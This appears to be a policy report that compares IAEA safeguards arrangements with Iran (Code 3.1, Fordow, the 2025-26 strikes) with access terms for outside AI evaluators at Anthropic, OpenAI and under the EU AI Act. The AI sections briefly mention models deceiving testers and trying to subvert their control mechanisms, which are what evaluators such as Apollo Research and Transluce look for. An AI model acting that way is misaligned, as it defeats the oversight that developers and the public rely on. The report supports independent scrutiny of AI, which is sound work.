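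Releasing documents after several decades removes much of the commercial risk, although an old floor plan may still help a thief if the building has not changed. Such a late release does not help someone who wants to know whether a plant is under adequate safeguards today.

The public has to rely mainly on summaries for current information. The IAEA publishes an annual Safeguards Statement with its conclusions for groups of States. In the statement for 2023, for example, the IAEA (2024) reported that it could draw no conclusions for four NPT parties because they had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The statements contain very little about the access on which such conclusions are based.

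The agency's full report for 2018 has more detailed figures, including an appendix with data on safeguards activities for each State and a section estimating the costs by State. The Director General asked the Board to release only the Safeguards Statement and the background to it. According to that background, inspectors met restrictions on access to locations, material and records in "a number of States", which it does not name. The full report soon appeared on a law blog anyway.

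The topics an attachment covers are less sensitive than the entries for a particular plant, and the published American and European rules already list those topics. A model attachment for each type of plant would also show outsiders where the IAEA normally expects to measure and watch. To judge a real plant, they would also need to know where its attachment departs from the model. The IAEA could report how many attachments do so, and in which respects, without identifying the plants. It could also publish the number of attachments that are missing or out of date, which would make delays easier to see without revealing trade secrets.

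## Can a State change the arrangements on its own?

The IAEA holds that a State cannot change the subsidiary arrangements on its own. The State and the agency agree on them together, so any change needs the consent of both. Iran has nevertheless twice stopped applying Code 3.1 of the General Part, which sets the deadline for telling the IAEA about a new nuclear plant. It did so in 2007 and 2021, and the IAEA could not make it resume.

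### Two versions of Code 3.1

In 1976, Iran accepted the original version, which normally requires a State to send design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Under the modified version of 1992, a State sends preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build, and adds detail during design, construction and commissioning.

Suppose a government decides in January 2030 to build an enrichment plant and expects the first uranium in January 2036. Under the modified code, it must tell the IAEA in January 2030, whereas under the original code it could wait until July 2035, when workers have probably installed most of the pipes. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) explained to the Board that visits during construction help inspectors make sure nobody builds in a route for diverting material.

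The difference matters most for a plant that a State does not want to declare. If satellite images show an undeclared plant under construction, a government under the original code can say it planned to report the plant later. Under the modified code, the construction is evidence of a violation, because the government must have decided to build before work began.

The IAEA began investigating allegations of clandestine nuclear activities in Iran in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2021), and Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz came to light. Iran then accepted the modified code in a letter dated 26 February 2003. This change was separate from the Additional Protocol, which Iran signed that December and applied provisionally until February 2006.

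Iran withdrew its acceptance four years later. On 24 March 2007 the UN Security Council adopted a further resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran*, a government spokesman announced the next day that Iran was suspending the code because of the latest UN sanctions, until the Security Council returned the case to the IAEA.

Iran gave the agency a different reason. In a letter of 29 March, it described the modified code as "accepted in 2003, but not yet ratified by the parliament" and said it would return to the 1976 version, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). The lack of ratification had not stopped Iran from accepting the code in 2003, so the timing suggests that the sanctions were the real cause. On 30 March, the IAEA asked Iran to reconsider.

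The dispute soon extended to inspectors' access. Iran had already submitted design information for the IR-40, a heavy water reactor under construction at Arak. In April 2007 it argued that inspectors had no reason to verify this information on site, because the reactor was so far from receiving nuclear material. Iran still kept inspectors out after the IAEA answered that Code 3.1 covers when a State submits design information, while the right to verify it comes from the safeguards agreement and does not depend on the stage of construction.

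### The Fordow plant

In a letter of 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant near the city of Qom (Sahimi, 2009, *Has Iran Violated Its Nuclear Safeguards Obligations?*). The plant, known as Fordow, was in a mountain tunnel on a military site. Iran submitted a preliminary design questionnaire on 18 October, and inspectors first visited the plant on 26 and 27 October (IAEA, 2009).

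Whether Iran had reported the plant too late depended on when it decided to build, and on whether it could return to the original code without the IAEA's consent:

| Iran's decision to build | If Iran could change the code alone | If it needed the IAEA's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Before 29 March 2007 | Late, because the modified code still applied | Late |
| After 29 March 2007 | On time, because no nuclear material was due within 180 days | Late |

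Iran said that its atomic energy organisation received the site in the second half of 2007 and that work on the enrichment plant began then. The IAEA had satellite images indicating construction there in 2002 and 2004, and continuously from 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. The images alone do not show that work on the plant began earlier than Iran said, since Iran could have dug the tunnel for another purpose before deciding to put centrifuges in it.

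The agency did not need to settle this, because it concluded that even on Iran's dates, the failure to give notice until September 2009 was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements. In November, a Board resolution, which the IAEA (2009) sent to the United Nations, called the construction of Fordow a "breach" of Iran's duty to suspend enrichment work but described the late notice only as "inconsistent" with its obligations. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* dismisses the milder word as a bureaucrat's way of saying that Iran had broken the rules. But the agency's lawyers had drawn a real distinction earlier that year, which depends on the legal status of the arrangements.

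### Do the arrangements bind a State?

The IAEA relies on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows paragraph 39 of the model and allows the two sides to change the arrangements "by agreement". Nothing in the safeguards agreement lets a State suspend part of the arrangements, so the IAEA concluded that Iran could not amend or suspend the code on its own.

Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, took the same view and answered the point about ratification. Iran never asked its parliament to ratify the original arrangements either, and it regularly agreed to later changes without a vote. For example, Iran accepted stronger safeguards at Natanz as the plant grew, which Acton says required changes to the arrangements. It agreed to one such package, including unannounced inspections, on 22 March 2007, a week before it told the IAEA that the modified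 code lacked ratification.

The law professor Daniel Joyner drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of ratification. In *The Qom Enrichment Facility* (2010), he argued that an international text is a treaty only if the parties intended it to bind them. The safeguards agreement shows this intention, because it entered into force when Iran confirmed that it had met its constitutional requirements, and any amendment needs the same step. Iran's constitution requires parliament to approve treaties and other international agreements. The subsidiary arrangements involve no such step, and officials can change them without parliament. Joyner inferred that they were probably non-binding guidelines, at least as Iran understood them.

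On this view, Iran's only firm duty was to provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material entered the plant. Fordow had no nuclear material or centrifuges in September 2009, so Iran had not clearly broken the law.

Joyner's argument does not support Iran's position. Iran claimed that the 1976 code, with its 180-day limit, applied and that the stricter 2003 change did not. If the arrangements are only guidelines, neither version binds Iran.

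The argument also depends on reading only part of a sentence in Article 42. Joyner quotes the words about providing information as early as possible, but in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), the same sentence begins by leaving the time limits for new facilities to the subsidiary arrangements. The treaty therefore relies on the arrangements for the deadline, even if they are not a treaty in their own right.

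Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, argues more broadly that the arrangements are part of the safeguards agreement, because the agreement refers to them so often that it would not be meaningful without them, and because they "enter into force" as a contract does. He thought it debatable, though, whether Iran had kept its side of the agreement.

States would also lose if the arrangements were not binding, because the arrangements contain the list of strategic points to which routine inspectors are confined. A government that treats its own deadlines as optional can hardly insist that inspectors keep to the list.

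The text thus supports the IAEA's position, but the best evidence is unavailable. Joyner noted that outsiders could not read Iran's arrangements or the letters of 1976, 2003 and 2007, which might show what the two sides intended.

### Does breaking the code break the agreement?

In March 2009, six months before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA's Legal Adviser gave the Board a more cautious answer than Acton's. Iran had failed to update its design information for the IR-40 and had submitted none for a planned power plant at Darkhovin. Both failures were inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements, but the Legal Adviser found it "difficult to conclude" that following the older code was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement.

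The reasoning was that Article 42 is broadly worded, and that the IAEA had accepted the original code, with its 180 days' notice, as satisfying it for some 22 years before 1992. More than 60 States with very little nuclear material were also not yet bound by anything like the modified code. It was therefore hard to argue that 180 days' notice no longer met the requirements of the agreement.

Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the IR-40, however, was inconsistent with the agreement itself, because Article 48 gives them the right to verify design information. The consequences of a violation can therefore depend on which document contains the rule.

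Even a clear breach carries no fixed penalty. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* explains that, under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report "non-compliance" to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Legal Adviser told the Board that the term had no special definition in this context and did not oblige the Board to take any particular action. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that a State has not diverted material, the Board may report the matter to the Security Council.

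The Security Council strengthened the code's legal position in 2010 by requiring Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including by applying the modified code. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA Director General describes Iran's failure to apply the code as contrary to the agreement, which goes further than the Legal Adviser did in 2009.

An arbitral tribunal could have settled the question, since either side may request one under Article 22 and its decisions are binding. If Iran had not named an arbitrator within 30 days, the IAEA could have asked the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. No tribunal appears to have ruled on the code, so the disagreement about its status remains open.

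### The 2015 deal and the halt in 2021

Iran returned to the modified code because of a political bargain. In its July 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, it agreed to apply the code in full and received sanctions relief. This commitment took effect on 16 January 2016. Iran also began provisionally applying the Additional Protocol again.

The United States left the deal in 2018. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the code and the Protocol, which it regarded as voluntary measures under the deal. The IAEA held that the code had been an obligation since 2003 and that the later deal's collapse did not affect it. Including the code in the deal led Iran to apply it again, but may also have made it look like a concession that Iran could withdraw.

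In 2023 Iranian officials announced sites and building work for several new reactors, but because of the halt the IAEA received no early design information for any of them. By June 2026, among States with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, only Iran did not apply the modified code. In September the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran was still developing new facilities without applying the code, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

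The effect of not applying the modified code is clearest at an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the IAEA cancelled because Israel began bombing Iran that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Design information under the safeguards agreement includes a plant's geographic location, so if Iran had been applying the modified code, the IAEA should have had the location from the time of the decision to build.

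### From the June 2025 strikes to the end of the Cairo agreement

The Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on the same day that Iran declared the Isfahan plant. The Board based this finding on Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places, not on Code 3.1.

The Israeli attacks lasted from 13 to 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The law went much further than the 2007 letter, which concerned only one code. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

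The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) also describes Grossi's proposal to treat the bombed and undamaged plants differently. Inspectors would continue their usual visits to the undamaged plants, with advance notice. For the bombed plants, Iran would first send updated design questionnaires and a special report on its enriched uranium, and then Iran and the IAEA would discuss how inspectors could enter safely.

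Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement on practical steps in Cairo on 9 September 2025. It covered inspections, notifications and the reports that Iran owed on the attacked plants and their nuclear material. Grossi said that technical staff would review the safeguards approach for each facility and that the document did not change either side's rights or obligations, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. The two sides were trying to settle, under pressure and after the attacks, the kind of practical details that subsidiary arrangements settle in advance.

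In October and November, inspectors made ten visits to seven undamaged facilities but made no progress toward inspecting the bombed ones. The IAEA reported that by 12 November Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

In a resolution on 20 November (IAEA, 2025), the Board demanded that Iran provide precise information on its nuclear material without delay and apply the modified code. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated, 72 days after signing it. Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation.

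### The attacks of 2026

Iran still let inspectors into some facilities. By 27 February 2026, they had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the June strikes, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA again stopped its work. Since then it has inspected only the Bushehr power plant.

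On 10 June the Board adopted another resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The Board stressed that Iran could not amend or suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally and was legally obliged to apply the modified code. It also demanded full information on nuclear material and plants, and access to verify that information.

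Little had changed by November. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards in full once "legal and actual conditions permit it". The IAEA encouraged Iran to consider gradual technical measures and said its inspectors could return at short notice.

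At the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed plants (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Grossi said that Iran now tied the inspectors' return to a wider deal (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي*, 2026).

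### Is there a procedure for a bombed plant?

Iran set out its case most fully before the June vote in *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution*, a non-paper, or unofficial diplomatic document. Iran argued that there are no established safeguards procedures for attacked facilities containing nuclear material. It said normal inspections there would require a new understanding with the IAEA, and could not begin until the attacks and threats had ended and people could safely assess the damage. It counted at least 17 waves of attacks between June 2025 and April 2026, and pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors.

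Parts of this argument are sound. None of the codes in the model General Part covers inspecting a plant after an air strike. The measurement points in a facility attachment may be under rubble, and nobody can do an ordinary stocktaking in a collapsed tunnel. Iran's warnings that the attacks might resume also proved correct.

However, Article 76's clause on unusual circumstances already requires Iran and the IAEA to make arrangements promptly when Iran wants to limit access. The lack of a ready-made procedure is therefore a reason to negotiate one. Iran ended the Cairo agreement, which had appeared to provide the understanding that Iran's non-paper calls for.

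The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", but Grossi wrote in a letter of 3 February 2026 that Iran's duty to cooperate under Article 3 could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. The agency had offered to discuss how to handle reports and access at the damaged plants, and Iran had not responded.

Some of the requests do not require inspectors to go near a damaged building. The IAEA has cited Article 68, the rule on special reports about possible losses and changes in containment, and Iran could at least report what it knows. For the Isfahan plant, the agency offered to examine the design documents in Tehran, at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

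Iran may also have a security reason to withhold even documents. It complained to the IAEA about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed the need for confidentiality. If a government expects air strikes, it has to consider that a plant's design information could help an attacker target the plant. The agency's duty to protect secrets may not reassure such a government, because a single leak could give the attacker that information.

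This concern might explain why Iran has not disclosed the location of the Isfahan plant since the strikes, but it cannot explain why Iran stopped applying the modified code more than four years before the strikes.

### What the text can still do

Because the modified code was precise, the IAEA needed only the date of the decision to build Fordow to show that Iran had failed to report it on time, and the date Iran itself gave was enough. If the only rule had been to report Fordow "as early as possible", the IAEA would have had to argue about what was possible.

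The records made under the arrangements also remain useful for a time. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms of this. If inspectors return, they can compare what they find with that figure. But they should normally check such material every month, and by November 2026 they had missed about 17 months of checks. They cannot tell from the old figure whether anyone has since moved the uranium or enriched it further.

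No provision in the arrangements could force a State to let inspectors in. Iran accepted the modified code after the discovery of Natanz and returned to it in exchange for sanctions relief, so outside pressure and incentives probably mattered more than the legal argument. The agreed text did make the return in 2016 simpler, because Iran could go back to existing wording.

Subsidiary arrangements are easy to change because officials can update them without a parliamentary vote, but Joyner took this as a sign that they are not binding. A main agreement could prevent this reading by stating that the arrangements are binding, that they need no separate ratification, and that neither side may suspend them on its own. If Iran's agreement had said this, Iran could not have relied on its argument about parliament or on Joyner's.

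The parties could also agree in advance on a procedure to follow if a site is attacked. It could set a deadline for a first report, name who decides when the site is safe to enter, and let inspectors examine documents elsewhere in the meantime. This would probably not have persuaded Iran to admit inspectors while it expected more bombing, but the IAEA could have asked for an agreed first step in July 2025 instead of having to negotiate a procedure with Iran after the strikes.

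## Where is outside evaluators' access to AI developers written down today?

No treaty obliges AI developers to admit inspectors. Evaluators gain access mainly through contracts with individual developers, and outsiders know most of these contracts only from the parties' announcements. Two laws go beyond these contracts. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model, and an Illinois law will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

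### The older contracts

Until 2026, evaluators mostly tested a new model shortly before its release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its process for this testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and included excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators received early *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. Some tested versions without the usual safeguards, and some could read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

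In return, an evaluator needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The outputs of an unreleased model were confidential, along with any work the evaluator based on them. "The terms and conditions of this Agreement" were also confidential, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers what limits it had worked under. Several evaluators published reports on OpenAI's models, but a reader would have struggled to tell whether OpenAI had asked them to leave anything out.

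METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, ran a broader exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company and then, after the companies approved what it could disclose, a public one. It designed the exercise to recur periodically instead of waiting for each new release, which matters because a company may use a model internally long before the public sees it. The exercise has something in common with the IAEA's State-level approach, which considers a state as a whole, because METR assessed each company as a whole.

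In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Outside evaluators' access had no agreed definition when Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there were no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

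### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplied them with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

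Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot make all its safety information public, because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

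METR published two reports on 5 November that show how the redactions work in practice. The first, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

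METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed what they were meant to hide.

The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is better evidence of METR's independence. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A developer with a veto could have stopped METR from publishing its view about the threshold.

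On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

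METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. Members of Parliament who want to check that estimate have only the text that everyone else has. INFCIRC/153, by contrast, lets the IAEA pass what its inspectors learn to its Board, where governments have seats.

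### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, which work within scopes agreed in advance. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A delay in publication may be reasonable if a report describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI set out seven principles for evaluators and asked for time to fix findings before they are published.

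Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that control them. OpenAI will first give the team selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitoring systems flagged. The team can also question the researchers responsible.

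METR's first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR may run the relevant checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model, and collect their answers. It may also read records of the model's attempts at tasks and of any misbehaviour that monitors caught. METR chooses what to investigate within that run.

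Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and its staff will analyse OpenAI's models from the inside. It will publish some of what it learns, but the main readers of its assessments will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

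The nonprofit research lab Transluce published the most detailed account of its access terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside the company, and read the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI will also show them selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents containing its *safety cases* (structured arguments that a system is safe enough).

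OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI pays the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

If the team reads in a transcript about a strange result from a test that is not on the agreed list, it can ask to see that test, and OpenAI decides whether to show it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can say so publicly and explain how the refusal affected its conclusions. It can also take the matter to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's managers but is part of the organisation under assessment.

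The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it may test at least one. If the internal model deceived its testers and the released ones did not, the public report could describe only the released ones. The committee would receive the full findings, which may be enough to get a problem fixed, but outsiders would not learn of the problem from Transluce.

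Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. Mowshowitz agrees, though he finds it plausible that the pilots satisfy the White House Accord. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

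### The government institutes

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models by agreement with developers. In August 2024 the US center, under its earlier name, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release, but it did not publish the texts. The British government has published its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are broad statements of cooperation and do not list the systems or records that the UK institute's staff may examine.

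In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private evaluators, and that outside assessors had tested early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch. This access is closer to that in the older contracts than to METR's desks at Anthropic. An institute that tests only the model it receives cannot learn much about how the developer uses a different model in its own research.

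Unlike a private evaluator, a government institute can handle classified information about, for example, nuclear or biological weapons. But its access to the developer still depends on an agreement, whose terms the developer can negotiate.

### Access under European and Illinois law

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a *general-purpose AI model* without the developer's agreement. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026.

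The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the documents it has already requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a *systemic risk*, a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

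Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose AI model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention model weights. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" includes examining them on the developer's computers, while a developer could answer that the Commission can test a model without examining its weights. INFCIRC/153 leaves similar room for argument about cameras.

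The Act leaves the details to *implementing acts*, which the Commission adopts. These must set out the arrangements and conditions for evaluations, including how the Commission selects and involves independent experts. They resemble the General Part because they apply to every provider, but they do not need a developer's agreement, whereas a State has to agree to its General Part. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider about its internal testing and safeguards. That would be a natural time to discuss which systems the experts need to see, although the Act does not require a written answer.

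An Article 92 evaluation is more like a special inspection than a routine one, because the Commission needs one of the two reasons to conduct it. The article does not provide for monthly or yearly visits.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to using independent external evaluators for their most capable models, though the developer still chooses the evaluator. Signatories are exempt in some cases, for instance if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

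Illinois has gone further on frequency with SB 315, a law signed in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first US state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A statute that applies to several companies cannot name the servers, logs or teams that matter at each one, so each developer and its auditor will have to settle those details, as the IAEA and a State do for a nuclear plant.

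### The terms side by side

The table compares the three private arrangements with the clearest published terms and the power in Article 92.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | European Commission, Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent creates the access | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce | Nobody's; the Commission makes a request with legal force |
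| Models and systems | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Selected released and unreleased models, and checkpoints | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | General-purpose AI models |
| What evaluators may see | Internal tools and systems, almost as the company's own risk team does | Training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | The model through an interface or other technical means, including source code |
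| When | Since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 | To check compliance or investigate a systemic risk |
| Limits on publication | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | The Act's confidentiality rules |
| What the public can read | The company's announcement and METR's notes on redactions | The evaluator's summary | The evaluator's summary | The full text of the law |

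It is less clear who can end the private arrangements early. Transluce's summary gives a length of six weeks but does not specify whether OpenAI could stop the work sooner. Anthropic offered access voluntarily, so it could presumably withdraw it, although doing so publicly would be embarrassing. A developer cannot cancel the Commission's power under Article 92, which applies as long as the developer offers the model in the EU.

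### The dismissals at OpenAI

Whether an employee who talks to an evaluator is helping with an assessment or leaking a secret can depend on rules the evaluator has never seen. In a dispute at OpenAI, for example, the company announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

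The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

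Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to METR could still send it a document that company policy protects. A company could also apply a vague policy strictly to an employee whose views it disliked.

Written channels would make such a case easier to judge, as they do at a nuclear plant, where Code 1 lists the contacts and inspectors have a right to see records. If an accountant at the fuel factory hands an inspector the ledger for the feed store, the accountant does not have to guess whether the employer will later call this a breach of trust, because both sides have already agreed that the inspector may see it.

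OpenAI's November programme has a protocol for discussions with employees. Apollo Research describes part of it in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. If a researcher tells Apollo something about a training run, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or it can be established independently by Apollo. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

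This protects OpenAI from a report that relies on one person's mistaken remark, and it gives readers a warning when the company will not confirm something. But it only covers what Apollo may publish. An employee would also want to know which questions they may answer and what happens if they say too much. An employee who remembers October may give short answers to be safe, and the evaluators would then miss some of the information they need.

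### Compared with a facility attachment

Some of these terms resemble nuclear inspection terms. The one named training run that METR may examine is rather like a strategic point, since the agreement fixes where METR may look and METR decides what to do there. OpenAI's right to approve staff resembles a State's right to object to an inspector. Evaluators who work on the company's premises and devices can read sensitive material without taking it away, as inspectors do with secret drawings kept under seal at an enrichment plant.

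The private agreements mostly lack a general duty behind them. A State's obligations under its safeguards agreement continue even while the State and the IAEA disagree about a facility attachment. Transluce's access comes only from its contract, so its right to access ends when the six weeks do. The AI Act creates a lasting duty for developers, but no document under it lists which systems at a particular company an evaluator may examine.

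Another difficulty is that OpenAI selects the tests that Transluce reviews and the models that Apollo Research examines. If it left out an awkward test, neither team would have a total to check its list against, whereas a drum missing from the fuel factory should leave a gap in the accounts. The teams could still notice a reference to the missing test elsewhere, and the large number of transcripts makes this more likely. Whether computer records could support something closer to a material balance depends on technical details of clusters, logs and weights.

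The IAEA also inspects under similar agreements in most countries, and no State can choose a different inspectorate. AI developers choose their evaluators and negotiate with each one separately. METR has broad access at Anthropic but access to only one training run at OpenAI, so if it reports more problems at Anthropic, that may be because it saw more there. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest, but a critical evaluator still might not be invited back.

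An evaluator also cannot take a disagreement to an outside tribunal, whereas the IAEA and a State usually can. Transluce can take its complaints only as far as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a research paper published in September 2026, identified seven questions to settle in such arrangements, covering scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Transluce's summary touches on all seven, but it falls well short of the paper's recommendations on duration, which were continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter.

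The AI arrangements are more open than nuclear practice in one respect. Transluce described its conditions before starting work, while the public cannot find out which strategic points the IAEA asked for and failed to get. Transluce has also promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and to document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A year earlier, OpenAI's sample contract had treated its terms as confidential.

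## What could inspectors check in a data centre, a training log or a set of weights?

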